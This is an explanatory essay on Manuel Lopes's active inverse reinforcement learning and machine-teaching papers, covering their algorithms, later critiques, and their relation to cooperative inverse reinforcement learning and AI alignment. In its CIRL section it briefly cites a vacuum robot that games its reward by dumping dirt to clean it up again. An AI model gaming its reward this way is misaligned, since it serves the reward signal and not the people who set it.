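# Manuel Lopes's work on active reward learning and teaching, and its place in the history of AI alignment

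## Inferring a goal from demonstrations, and the 2009 algorithm that chooses what to ask

Manuel Lopes is a machine learning and robotics researcher and an associate professor at Instituto Superior Técnico, the University of Lisbon's engineering school. He earned his doctorate there and, according to LUMLIS, a machine-learning unit hosted by the school, has also worked at VTT in Finland, Plymouth University and the French institute INRIA. Two of his papers address a problem that later became central to AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system's objective match what people want. In the first, from 2009, a machine chooses which demonstrations to request while it infers a person's goal. The second, which he wrote with Maya Cakmak in 2012, is about choosing the demonstrations that best teach a goal.

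Alignment researchers published related methods from 2016 on. A later paper may cite an earlier one, use the same method, or share its aim, and any of these can easily happen without the others. Two groups can find the same method independently, and a researcher can borrow a method for a purpose its inventors never had. Only citations leave a direct record, and some are included merely out of courtesy.

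### Rewards and behaviour

All of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function that gives each state or action a number, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. For a robot crossing a room, the states are its positions, the actions are steps in four directions, and the reward might be 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total discounted reward. Q∗(x, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state x and follows the best policy afterwards.

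In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually writes the reward function and the machine works out a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine infers the reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function still applies in situations the demonstrator never showed and on a machine with a different body, where a copied movement may fail.

Behaviour never determines a unique reward. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Scarce data add to the ambiguity. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who sets a vase in the middle of a table. The goal may be to place the vase in the middle, anywhere on the table, or above a cup.

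Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, accepts the ambiguity and keeps a probability for every candidate reward. For this it needs a model of how a demonstrator with reward r would act. The usual model supposes that people mostly choose well and sometimes slip:

P(a | x, r) = exp(η Q∗(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(η Q∗(x, b))

At η = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as η grows the demonstrator almost always picks the best action. Serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, so even an imperfect demonstration shows something about how the actions rank. The learner multiplies together the probabilities of all the demonstrated state-action pairs and the prior probability of r, then rescales so that the probabilities of all reward functions total one. The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities over reward functions after seeing the data.

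### Asking where the candidate rewards disagree

Earlier IRL methods worked with whatever states the demonstrator happened to show. Active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask about, was already common elsewhere in machine learning, and Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought it into IRL. Their learner starts from a small batch of demonstrations and then repeats a loop:

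1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior, so that likelier rewards turn up more often.
2. Compute the policy that goes with each one.
3. For every state, measure how much these policies disagree about the action.
4. Ask the expert what to do in the state with the most disagreement.
5. Add the answer to the data, recompute the posterior and start again.

The third step uses a measure of how much the sampled policies disagree in a given state. Each sampled policy assigns each action a probability between 0 and 1. For each action, the method divides that range into K equal intervals and records the share μ(k) of the samples that falls in interval k. The entropy of these shares, −Σ μ(k) log μ(k), is zero if all the samples fall in one interval and largest if they are spread evenly. Averaging the entropy over the actions gives the mean entropy of the state. If half the sampled policies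 go left and half go right, the mean entropy is log 2. If they all go left, it is zero, and asking the expert about that state would waste the expert's time.

The algorithm learns rewards but measures uncertainty about actions, for two reasons. The posterior covers whole reward functions, so its spread doesn't show which state to ask about. The expert also answers with an action, which can separate two candidate rewards only if they predict different behaviour in that state. Lopes and colleagues mention the limiting case of a state with a single available action, where the learner gains nothing by asking even if it knows nothing about the reward. They also distinguish two sources of ignorance. The learner may not yet know the right action in some states, which it can learn by asking. But many rewards share the same policy, so some uncertainty about the reward would remain even if the learner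 knew the entire policy, whichever states it asked about.

In their smallest example, twenty-one states stand for the numbers from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the two actions move one step left or right. The reward is a parabola, r(x) = θ₁(x − θ₂)², with both parameters unknown to the learner. The true reward is −(x − 0.15)², which peaks at 0.15. The expert first demonstrates moving inwards from each of the three states at either end. The learner can infer from this that the curve has a peak rather than a trough, and that the peak lies between −0.8 and 0.8.

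The learner first asks about state 0, where the right answer is to move right, so the peak must lie above 0. It then asks about 0.3 (left), 0.1 (right) and 0.2 (left), and by the fifth round it has converged on the optimal policy. Lopes and colleagues liken this to bisection, which finds a point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The comparison is fairly close, since the peak could have been in any of sixteen gaps between neighbouring states, and sixteen possibilities take four yes-or-no answers to narrow down to one, though strict halving would have asked about 0.4 second. The learner cannot tell this way whether the peak is at 0.15 or, say, 0.12, because every peak between 0.1 and 0.2 makes the same action best in all 21 states.

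### Why structure in the reward decides the saving

The benefit of active queries varies widely between problems. Lopes and colleagues compared them with randomly chosen states on two square grids, averaging each result over 50 trials. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, active queries reached the same error with about a third of the samples. On a 10 × 10 grid where the reward in each cell could be anything from 0 to 1, active queries had no apparent advantage, and any small gain did not justify the extra computation.

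The two tests also differ in grid size and questions per round (ten against two), so the comparison is not controlled, but the reason for the gap is clear enough. When only the goal's position is unknown, one answer gives information about the whole grid. If the expert steps north, every goal to the south becomes unlikely, which also narrows down the right action in cells that nobody asked about. Asking about a well-chosen cell can split the remaining candidates roughly in half. When each cell has its own independent reward, the expert's action in one cell gives no information about the right action in another.

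Melo and Lopes (2013) analyse the general case in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With |A| actions and |X| states there are |A| to the power |X| policies (4 to the power 100 for the 10 × 10 grid), and each is optimal under some non-trivial reward. A learner that admits all those rewards has to sample every state, so choosing the order carefully helps almost not at all. A prior that favours similar rewards in different states would let an answer in one state inform others, even without a formula for the reward.

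Computation was a second limit. Sampling from the full posterior means solving an MDP for every sample, and a 100-state problem required solving around 12,000 MDPs. For the grid tests, the team therefore used a faster version that finds a single likely reward and samples only near it. This version solved about 70 MDPs for the same 100-state problem, but it is risky if the posterior has several separate peaks, since the samples then cover only one.

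The 2009 work ended with a hope that someone could establish in theory when active queries help. Melo and Lopes, who call the earlier paper a preliminary version of theirs, supplied a first result. Their algorithm, GBS-IRL, starts from a finite list of candidate rewards and treats the policy that goes with each as a hypothesis. In every state the hypotheses vote on the action, with their posterior probabilities as weights. The learner generally asks where the winning action has the weakest support. Under certain conditions, the chance that it has picked the wrong hypothesis after t questions is at most |H|(1 − λ)^t. Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the expert's error rate and on how informative the available questions are. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to ask

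t ≥ (1/λ) log(|H|/δ)

questions. The logarithm is what one would expect from bisection: doubling the list of candidates adds only a fixed number of questions.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. Each hypothesis must have exactly one best action per state, and the learner must overestimate the expert's error rate. Any two regions of the state space must also be connected by a chain of steps, with the best action changing under at most one hypothesis at each step. Melo and Lopes show that an unrestricted set of rewards violates this last condition, so the theorem does not cover the kind of problem in which active queries had failed in 2009. The method did well in structured problems. In a simulated driving task with 16,875 states, it identified the right reward after about ten answers, although the list of 500 candidates always included that reward.

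### Uncertainty that does not matter

The 2009 rule treats all disagreement alike, so the learner may ask about a state that the agent will hardly ever reach, or one where either action would be fine. Cohn, Durfee and Singh made this their main objection in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), arguing that reducing uncertainty about the policy is "only a proxy" for acting well. They proposed scoring questions by expected myopic gain instead. For each possible answer to a question, the learner updates its posterior, finds the new best policy, and computes how much more long-term reward that policy earns than the old one. The question's score is the average of these gains, weighted by the probability of each answer.

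They compared the two rules in a "puddle world", a 21 × 21 grid with two centres that give off reward or penalty. The results depended largely on the discount factor. At 0.2, where only rewards near the starting point count, the 2009 rule did no better than random questions because it ignored when a decision would be needed. At 0.9, expected gain did better from the second query to the fourth. At 0.99 the gap narrowed, and the 2009 rule did better on the fourth and fifth queries. At 0.999 expected gain again did better. The penalty for passing close to a puddle was then negligible next to the reward for settling in the right place, and expected gain concentrated its questions on the goal.

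Scoring questions by their consequences is slow. In a driving simulation, the 2009 rule evaluated a question about 200 times faster. When the learner had less than about three seconds to choose, the 2009 rule found better questions because it could evaluate more of them. A hybrid did at least as well as either rule at every time limit. It used the 2009 rule to rank 16 random questions, then scored them by expected gain in that order. So Cohn and colleagues are right about the objective, but their own results suggest that the entropy rule is still useful as a fast filter. On small random problems, Melo and Lopes found little difference between expected gain and GBS-IRL, which is also based only on actions. Random problems are a lenient test, because they aren't designed to contrast harmless states with disastrous ones.

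Brown and colleagues raise the same objection and add that the 2009 algorithm has no meaningful stopping point. For each starting state, their own learner computes how much reward its current best policy would lose under each sampled reward function, then takes a high percentile of those losses, such as the 95th, which is known in finance as value at risk. It asks about the state where this value is highest and stops once the value is below a safety threshold for every state.

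In one of their example grids, both rules choose the same first question. For the second, the 2009 entropy rule picks another state next to a blue cell, although an agent starting on that side cannot avoid blue. The risk-aware rule instead picks a state next to a yellow cell. On 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, the risk-aware rule also reduced the learned policy's loss faster than the entropy rule did.

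### Active IRL in 2025 and 2026

Two papers from 2025 credit Lopes and his co-authors with introducing the concept of active IRL in 2009: *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, and *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Bajgar and colleagues also offer a two-state counterexample to the entropy rule. In one state the first action earns 5 or 7 and the second earns 1, so the first is certainly best, though its exact reward is uncertain. In the other state both actions probably earn 3 but might earn 2, so the best action is in doubt. By their calculation the first state has entropy 1.0 and the second 0.86, so a learner following the rule would ask about the first state, where it already knows what to do. But the calculation counts any difference between action probabilities as a disagreement,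 however small. In the first state, the expert's probability of choosing the first action is roughly 0.9997 if that action earns 5 and 0.99999 if it earns 7. The 2009 method sorts probabilities into intervals before it computes the entropy, and unless there are thousands of intervals, both fall into the top one and the entropy is zero. With a much noisier expert the two probabilities would be further apart, and the objection could hold.

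Bajgar and colleagues' own rule selects the question that should reveal most about the learner's regret, the reward it loses by acting suboptimally. They prove a bound on the expected number of questions the learner needs before its regret is small with high probability, and they describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. They do not cite Melo and Lopes's 2013 bound, which already allowed for noisy answers but concerned finding the right hypothesis rather than regret, and held under narrower conditions. In their 8 × 8 grid experiments, the new rules beat the 2009 one, while the risk-aware rule roughly matched the new ones.

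Two rewards may lead to the same behaviour in one environment, and then no choice of states can tell them apart. They may lead to different behaviour once a wall moves or the friction changes. The newest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), therefore lets the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates. The learner first takes the available environments in turn, then requests demonstrations wherever it has most left to learn. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

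On a set of 100 mazes, a version of the method that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in order did after 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal, where an expert's aimless wandering shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same. The mazes are still small, with 49 states, a program plays the expert, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

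The stated purpose of active IRL has changed more than the size of its problems. Lopes and colleagues wanted to estimate a reward about as accurately as other methods with fewer demonstrations, to reduce the burden of collecting them and make interaction with the expert easier. They do not discuss AI risk. Bajgar and colleagues hope their work will improve alignment. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principles for beneficial AI, under which a machine pursues only human preferences, is initially uncertain about them and learns them from human behaviour. The later paper cites the earlier one and shares its method, but only the later one is concerned with alignment. Lopes's biography at LUMLIS lists his interests as machine learning for computational biology, robotics, sensing, human-machine collaboration and data analysis. It does not mention alignment or AI risk, so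 it provides no basis for attributing a view on either to him.

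## Choosing demonstrations that teach a goal: the 2012 study

In the 2009 algorithm, the learner chooses the questions and the expert answers them. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012), Cakmak and Lopes instead have a teacher who knows the reward function choose the demonstrations that will convey it to an IRL learner most quickly. They cite the 2009 paper among the works that inspired their method.

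The problem belongs to algorithmic teaching, which many later authors call machine teaching. This field studies how to choose the smallest set of examples that conveys a target to a learner. Before the 2012 study, it had dealt only with classification, where each example is a single item with a label. Cakmak and Lopes extended it to tasks in which one choice leads to the next.

Cakmak and Lopes had two uses in mind for their algorithm. The first was automatic tutoring, for instance of trainee pilots and surgeons. The tutor has the reward function but teaches by example, because it cannot copy numbers into a person as it could into a machine. The second was to help people teach personal robots or virtual assistants. The algorithm cannot choose the demonstrations in this case, because it needs the reward as numbers, which an ordinary user could rarely supply. But people can learn what a good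 demonstration looks like from the ones it chooses on problems with a known reward. Both uses are meant to make teaching more efficient, and Cakmak and Lopes do not discuss AI risk.

### Why a teacher can need fewer examples than a learner who asks

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple case. A learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example is a number labelled "above" or "below". The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to get within 0.001 of the threshold. If it picks the numbers itself, it needs about 10, using bisection. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, however precise the answer has to be.

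A learner is at a disadvantage when it chooses the questions, because it must choose each one before it knows the answer. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, express this in bits, where one bit is the information gained by halving the remaining possibilities. A learner that picks its own questions, each with two possible answers, gains at most one bit per answer on average. A teacher already knows the answers, so it can pick a question whose answer rules out, say, three quarters of the possibilities. In their simulations, the teacher showed the learner pairs of behaviours with the better one marked, and needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose the pairs itself.

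### Cutting down the space of feature weights

The 2012 method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a state:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + w_k f_k(s)

On a map, the features might be types of terrain. The learner knows the features but not the weights. Since rewards add up along a path, the long-term value of an action is also a weighted sum, w · μ. Here μ lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter, with later encounters discounted.

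When the teacher takes action a in a state where b was also possible, the learner infers that a is at least as good:

w · (μ_a − μ_b) ≥ 0

This condition limits the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through zero. A demonstrated path contains many choices, often with several rejected alternatives at each, and the weights that remain possible are those that satisfy all the resulting conditions. Cakmak and Lopes measure the learner's uncertainty by the volume of this region. To estimate it, they restrict each weight to a fixed range, so that the weights lie in a cube, then draw random points from the cube and calculate the fraction that satisfies every condition.

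In an example with two terrains and no discounting, each terrain's weight lies between −1 and 1, so the possible pairs of weights fill a square centred on zero. The teacher crosses one cell of the first terrain rather than one of the second, which shows that w₁ ≥ w₂ and leaves half of the square. The teacher then crosses one cell of each terrain when it could have stayed put for a reward of zero, which shows that w₁ ≥ −w₂ and leaves a quarter. A third choice showing that w₁ ≥ 2w₂ removes only a sixteenth of the square. It would have removed half if it had come first, but the earlier demonstrations already excluded most of the same weights.

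The algorithm computes the optimal policy from the true weights. It then follows that policy from every possible start state, calculates how much volume each path would remove, and adds the path that would remove the most. It repeats this until the remaining volume is small enough. If several actions tie for best, it picks the start state whose possible paths would remove the most volume on average, then samples some paths from there and keeps the best.

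On the test maps, the algorithm chose demonstrations that start where two routes are equally good or nearly so. In Task 1, the two terrains carry the same penalty, and the robot takes the shortest route to a star. The algorithm chose a single demonstration, which starts at the farthest cell from which two routes to the star are equally long. In Task 2, dark terrain carries a higher penalty, and the demonstration starts where a long route over light terrain is only slightly better than a short one over dark terrain. A path that starts right beside the star would teach very little, since almost any weights that favour the star would produce it.

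### The greedy guarantee

Finding the best set of demonstrations is a hard combinatorial problem, so the algorithm picks them greedily, one at a time. Cakmak and Lopes give a theorem about how much worse the resulting set can be than the best one, but the inequality they print cannot be right. Their score G is minus the share of the volume that remains, and the theorem is G(greedy) ≥ (1 − 1/e) G(best), where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. If the best set of a given size leaves 10% of the volume, then G(best) = −0.1, and a greedy set of that size must score at least −0.063. The greedy set would then leave at most 6.3% of the volume, which is impossible because no set of that size can leave less than 10%. The inequality fails in this way whenever the best set leaves any volume.

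The problem is easy to fix by using the volume removed, 1 + G, in place of G. Alexanderian's *A brief note on approximate optimization of submodular functions* outlines the standard theory of greedy choice, which applies to functions that are never negative, equal zero for the empty set, never fall as the set grows, and have diminishing returns. G equals −1 for the empty set, but 1 + G meets all the conditions, so greedy choice removes at least 63% of what the best set of the same size removes. If the best set removes 90% of the volume, greedy choice removes at least about 57%. That could leave 43% of the volume instead of 10%, so the theorem offers limited assurance, and the case for the method rests mostly on the experiments.

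### Simulated learners and human teachers

In simulation, Cakmak and Lopes compared the chosen demonstrations with ones from random start states. All of them followed the optimal policy, so only the selection differed. To reach similar performance, the learner needed on average 16 times as many random demonstrations in Tasks 1 and 2, and 8 times as many in Tasks 3 and 4, where the robot heads for one of two treasures. However, these results come from small maps with only three features, which Cakmak and Lopes chose partly because people could easily understand them.

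They then tested whether people could learn to select demonstrations this way. They recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one task, with 10 guided and 10 unguided participants per task. Participants clicked on a cell, saw the optimal path from there and decided whether to show it to the robot, so nobody could demonstrate a wrong move. The guidance, a few sentences that were the same for every task, recommended paths that show all the types of terrain and start where the alternatives are also good options.

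| Task | Optimal teachers, unguided | Optimal teachers, guided | Volume left, unguided | Volume left, guided | Volume left by the algorithm | p for the difference in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | below 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.06 |

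Only 5 of the 40 unguided teachers chose an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 guided ones. Cakmak and Lopes write that the effect was statistically significant only in Task 3, with positive trends in Tasks 2 and 4. Their table instead shows a significant effect in Task 2 and a positive trend in Task 3. The averages and spreads they report fit the table, so they probably named the wrong task in the text. Ten people per group is also few for testing each task separately. Across all four tasks, a gap as large as 5 against 17 would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

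The study scored people by the volume their demonstrations removed, and the guidance described in words what earns a high score. The study therefore shows that people can follow the advice, but not how much better a robot would behave as a result. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) comes closer to testing that. In it, 20 novices used a slider to reward a robot arm's movements, and half of them also saw the ideal reward during practice. This guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the practised skill and by 70% on one they had not practised. The participants gave rewards rather than demonstrations, so the result supports the general aim of training better teachers more than it supports the 2012 method.

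### Covering half-spaces instead of measuring volume

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the method should aim to limit how much reward the learner's policy loses, rather than to reach a small remaining volume. The volume at which that loss becomes acceptable differs from task to task. The method never stops if the volume threshold is too low, and it gives the learner too few demonstrations if the threshold is too high.

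The method also stops too early when the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state. The learner infers that w · μ_a = w · μ_b, and the weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice with no volume, so the method treats the weights as fully determined. Counting random points also stops working as the number of features grows, because the remaining region becomes too small to hit. Even with three features, the best demonstration in Task 2 left only 0.0006 of the cube, or about 6 points in every 10,000.

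Brown and Niekum's own algorithm uses half-spaces instead of volumes. It lists the half-spaces that together define all the weights under which the teacher's policy is optimal, and discards the redundant ones. It then repeatedly adds the candidate path that covers the largest number of uncovered half-spaces, until all are covered. Any weights the learner then infers will lead to an optimal policy, unless they make every state equally good.

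Brown and Niekum compared the volume and set-cover methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features. With ten million sample points, the volume method took almost three hours per grid and chose 8.5 state-action pairs on average, and the learner's policy was wrong in 19% of states. The set-cover method took about a second and chose 17 pairs, and the policy was wrong in 0.7% of states. Ties may explain part of the gap, but in a further test with a teacher that always resolved ties the same way, the volume method still chose too few demonstrations once there were ten or more features.

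They also claim an approximation factor of 1 − 1/e for their algorithm. That factor applies to covering as many half-spaces as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. For finding the smallest set of demonstrations that covers every half-space, the usual bound for a greedy algorithm is weaker and grows with the logarithm of the number of half-spaces.

A near-optimal teaching sequence also serves as a benchmark for active IRL, since a learner that chooses its own questions can hardly do better than a teacher who knows the reward. On 100 random grids, the 2009 entropy rule ended up no better than asking random questions, while the later risk-aware rule came close to the benchmark.

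One environment may not be enough to identify a reward, so Villin and colleagues let their learner choose among several. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues prove that this limit remains even with unlimited feedback. Their teacher uses set cover twice, first to choose the environments and then to choose the feedback within them. On 6 × 6 grids, a learner taught this way lost no reward in ten held-out test layouts, while a learner given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback clearly did. Larian and colleagues credit Brown and Niekum with introducing machine teaching for IRL. They cite Cakmak and Lopes for the more general point that teaching sequential tasks involves structure that classification lacks.

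### Taking account of the learner

The 2012 and set-cover teachers fix their demonstrations in advance, without testing what the learner has learned. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) adapted the demonstrations to the learner's progress. In a driving simulator, one of their teachers tests the learner every five rounds, then gives demonstrations where the learner's expected reward differs most from the teacher's. When the learner could already avoid cars and stones, this teacher concentrated on grass, pedestrians and reserved lanes, and the learner improved much faster than with random demonstrations. But when the learner's reward model was too simple to represent one of the lessons, the teacher kept repeating that lesson, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations.

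Some learners cannot or will not copy the teacher. *Learner-aware Teaching*, by Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, describes a grid where stars are worth 1 and plus signs 0.9, and a learner that avoids certain cells near the stars. If the teacher demonstrates the best policy, going to a star, the learner imitates it as closely as it can while avoiding those cells. The learner earns more if the teacher instead demonstrates a second-best policy that it can follow.

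A teacher's idea of what the learner knows can also go out of date. In simulations by Mirenzi and Admoni, four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, and wasted rounds on things the learner already knew. They needed about 1.1 rounds per feature weight, compared with 0.8 for teachers who always knew what the learner had learned and 1.6 for a learner that chose its own questions. When the learner began each turn by showing the teacher something it had already learned, the figure fell to about 0.95. A trial with 101 people also found a small benefit.

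When the learner is a person, as in Cakmak and Lopes's tutoring systems, the most informative demonstrations may be too subtle to follow. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts the set-cover method by favouring uncluttered scenes and small changes between demonstrations. This helped people predict a robot's behaviour in difficult tests, but ordering the demonstrations from easy to hard had no strong effect.

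A learner can also do better if it takes into account that someone is teaching it. Brown and Niekum built one that factors in why the teacher chose this demonstration over others. It gives a reward a lower probability if the demonstration would have been a poor way to teach it, even if the behaviour fits that reward. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner learned more from well-chosen demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL did. People seem to adapt their demonstrations to a learner. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, found that people perform a task differently when they mean to teach it, and that even standard IRL algorithms learn better from those performances.

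## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: teaching as part of a shared task

In the 2012 study, the teacher's only aim is to teach. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a person who mainly wants a job done and a robot that could help if it knew what the job was. Teaching the robot takes effort that could go into the job itself, so the person teaches only if the robot's better help makes up for it.

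"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" is about AI alignment, which it calls value alignment. It opens with a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960: if people cannot easily stop a machine, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. Such purposes are easy to get wrong. A vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

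Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using IRL to have a robot watch a person, infer the person's reward function and pursue it. The first is that the robot could adopt the reward as its own. After watching someone make coffee every morning, it could end up wanting coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring that person coffee. They fix this by giving the robot one permanent objective, the person's reward, and treating whatever it learns as information about that objective. The deeper flaw is that IRL assumes people act efficiently, as if nobody needed to learn from them, and efficient behaviour can be a poor way to teach. For example, someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is.

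### The game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human and a robot. It has the states, transition probabilities and discount factor of an MDP, but both players act, and the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on a parameter θ. The value of θ is drawn at the start from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the value. At each step both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Both therefore gain when the robot learns about θ, although the reward function has no term for teaching or learning.

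Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL always has an optimal pair of policies that depend only on the current state and the robot's belief, meaning its posterior over θ. In most games with private information, a player's best action can depend on the whole history and on guesses about the other player's guesses. In CIRL, θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. Both players have seen everything else, so the past matters only for what it reveals about θ, which the robot's belief already includes.

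The proof imagines a coordinator who sees what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. This turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state, a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The result assumes that the players can agree on their strategies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave for later work the question of how a person and a robot would arrive at matching strategies on their own.

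### Paperclips and staples

The main example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows why an expert demonstration may not be the best way to teach a robot. A person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

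When the robot can learn nothing more, it does best by acting as if θ were equal to the average value it expects for θ. Suppose it assumes that it is watching an expert, who always makes the more valuable items. If it sees two staples made, it infers that θ is below 0.5. The average is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so if the robot sees that, it makes 50 of each.

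Now let the true θ be 0.49:

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples (the expert choice) | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1 from the robot. For any θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. These totals are equal when θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

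This is enough to prove Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem that in some games the human's best response to a robot running IRL is not to act as an expert. Averaged over all values of θ, however, teaching adds only about 0.27, or 0.4%, to the 69 that the two players earn with expert demonstrations.

The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2016 and published its four reviews of the paper. One reviewer asked whether the result arises only because the human and the robot have different actions to choose from. In this example it does, because a robot with the same three options as the person could copy an expert's choice, which would be best for both of them. But copying also fails when the robot has the same actions and faces a different situation, as in the paper's experiment.

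### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

In the experiment, a simulated human steers a robot around a grid from a start in the middle, and the robot then has to act alone from a random position. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each of which is strongest at a known point and fades with distance. The expert demonstration simply collects as much reward as possible. The instructive one maximises

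φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) counts the features along the path τ, and φ_θ is the feature count that a robot running IRL would expect from a person with weights θ. The first term is the reward the path earns. The second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading picture, and η sets its importance.

In one illustration, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested 500 random reward settings with 3 features and again with 10. Instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret (lost reward) than expert ones, and the robot's estimates of the reward weights were closer to the truth. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be good but not perfect. Many rewards share the same optimal path, so a robot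 that expects perfection cannot tell them apart.

The reviewers had doubts about this evidence too. One wanted results with real data, and another suspected that the expert did badly because the robot saw only one path. That suspicion is reasonable, since an expert who started from several places would have had to reveal more of the map. A third called the proof of the POMDP result "either wrong or not clear enough", though later researchers have built on that result.

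### The citation of Cakmak and Lopes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Cakmak and Lopes in their discussion of optimal teaching and devote a paragraph to the 2012 study. They describe its method as an approximate algorithm for the human player that greedily minimises the entropy of the robot's belief. Cakmak and Lopes instead measured the volume of the set of remaining weights, but the two measures agree if the robot considers all those weights equally likely, because the entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of its volume. The description is therefore fair, and it makes the 2012 teaching method one possible strategy for the human in the 2016 game.

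The two approaches still differ in what the human wants. For Cakmak and Lopes, the goal is learning, and the teacher mainly chooses where each optimal path starts. In CIRL, the human teaches because it increases the shared reward. The human may choose a worse action because it is more informative, but has no reason to teach more than the task requires. In the paperclip example, a person with θ = 0.2 makes two staples. The robot never finds out the exact value of θ, but it learns enough to make the right thing. Every demonstration in the grid experiment starts from the same place, so the experiment does not show whether sacrificing reward teaches any better than choosing a good starting point.

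The 2016 paper's reference list does not include the 2009 paper or any other work on active IRL, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect optimal robots to engage in active learning. They could have found the 2009 paper through the 2012 study, which cites it, but nothing in the 2016 paper indicates that they did.

CIRL also draws on earlier work by Stuart Russell, one of its four authors, who proposed learning rewards from behaviour in 1998 and published algorithms for IRL with Andrew Ng in 2000. Cakmak and Lopes also cite the paper by Ng and Russell, so part of what the 2012 and 2016 papers share comes from a common source. A third source for CIRL is the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues (2014), in which an assistant helps a person whose goal it cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as a special case of CIRL. They see the main difference as Fern and colleagues' choice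 to model the person as part of the environment, which leaves out the person's incentive to teach.

### Do people teach as the model expects?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would give demonstrations that teach well rather than ones that earn the most reward. Ho and colleagues had some evidence of this from an experiment in which people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others lost them points. People who knew that a learner would watch them took detours over several safe colours and even looped back and forth between them. But they lost no points by doing this, because the extra tiles were safe, so the detours only took them more time.

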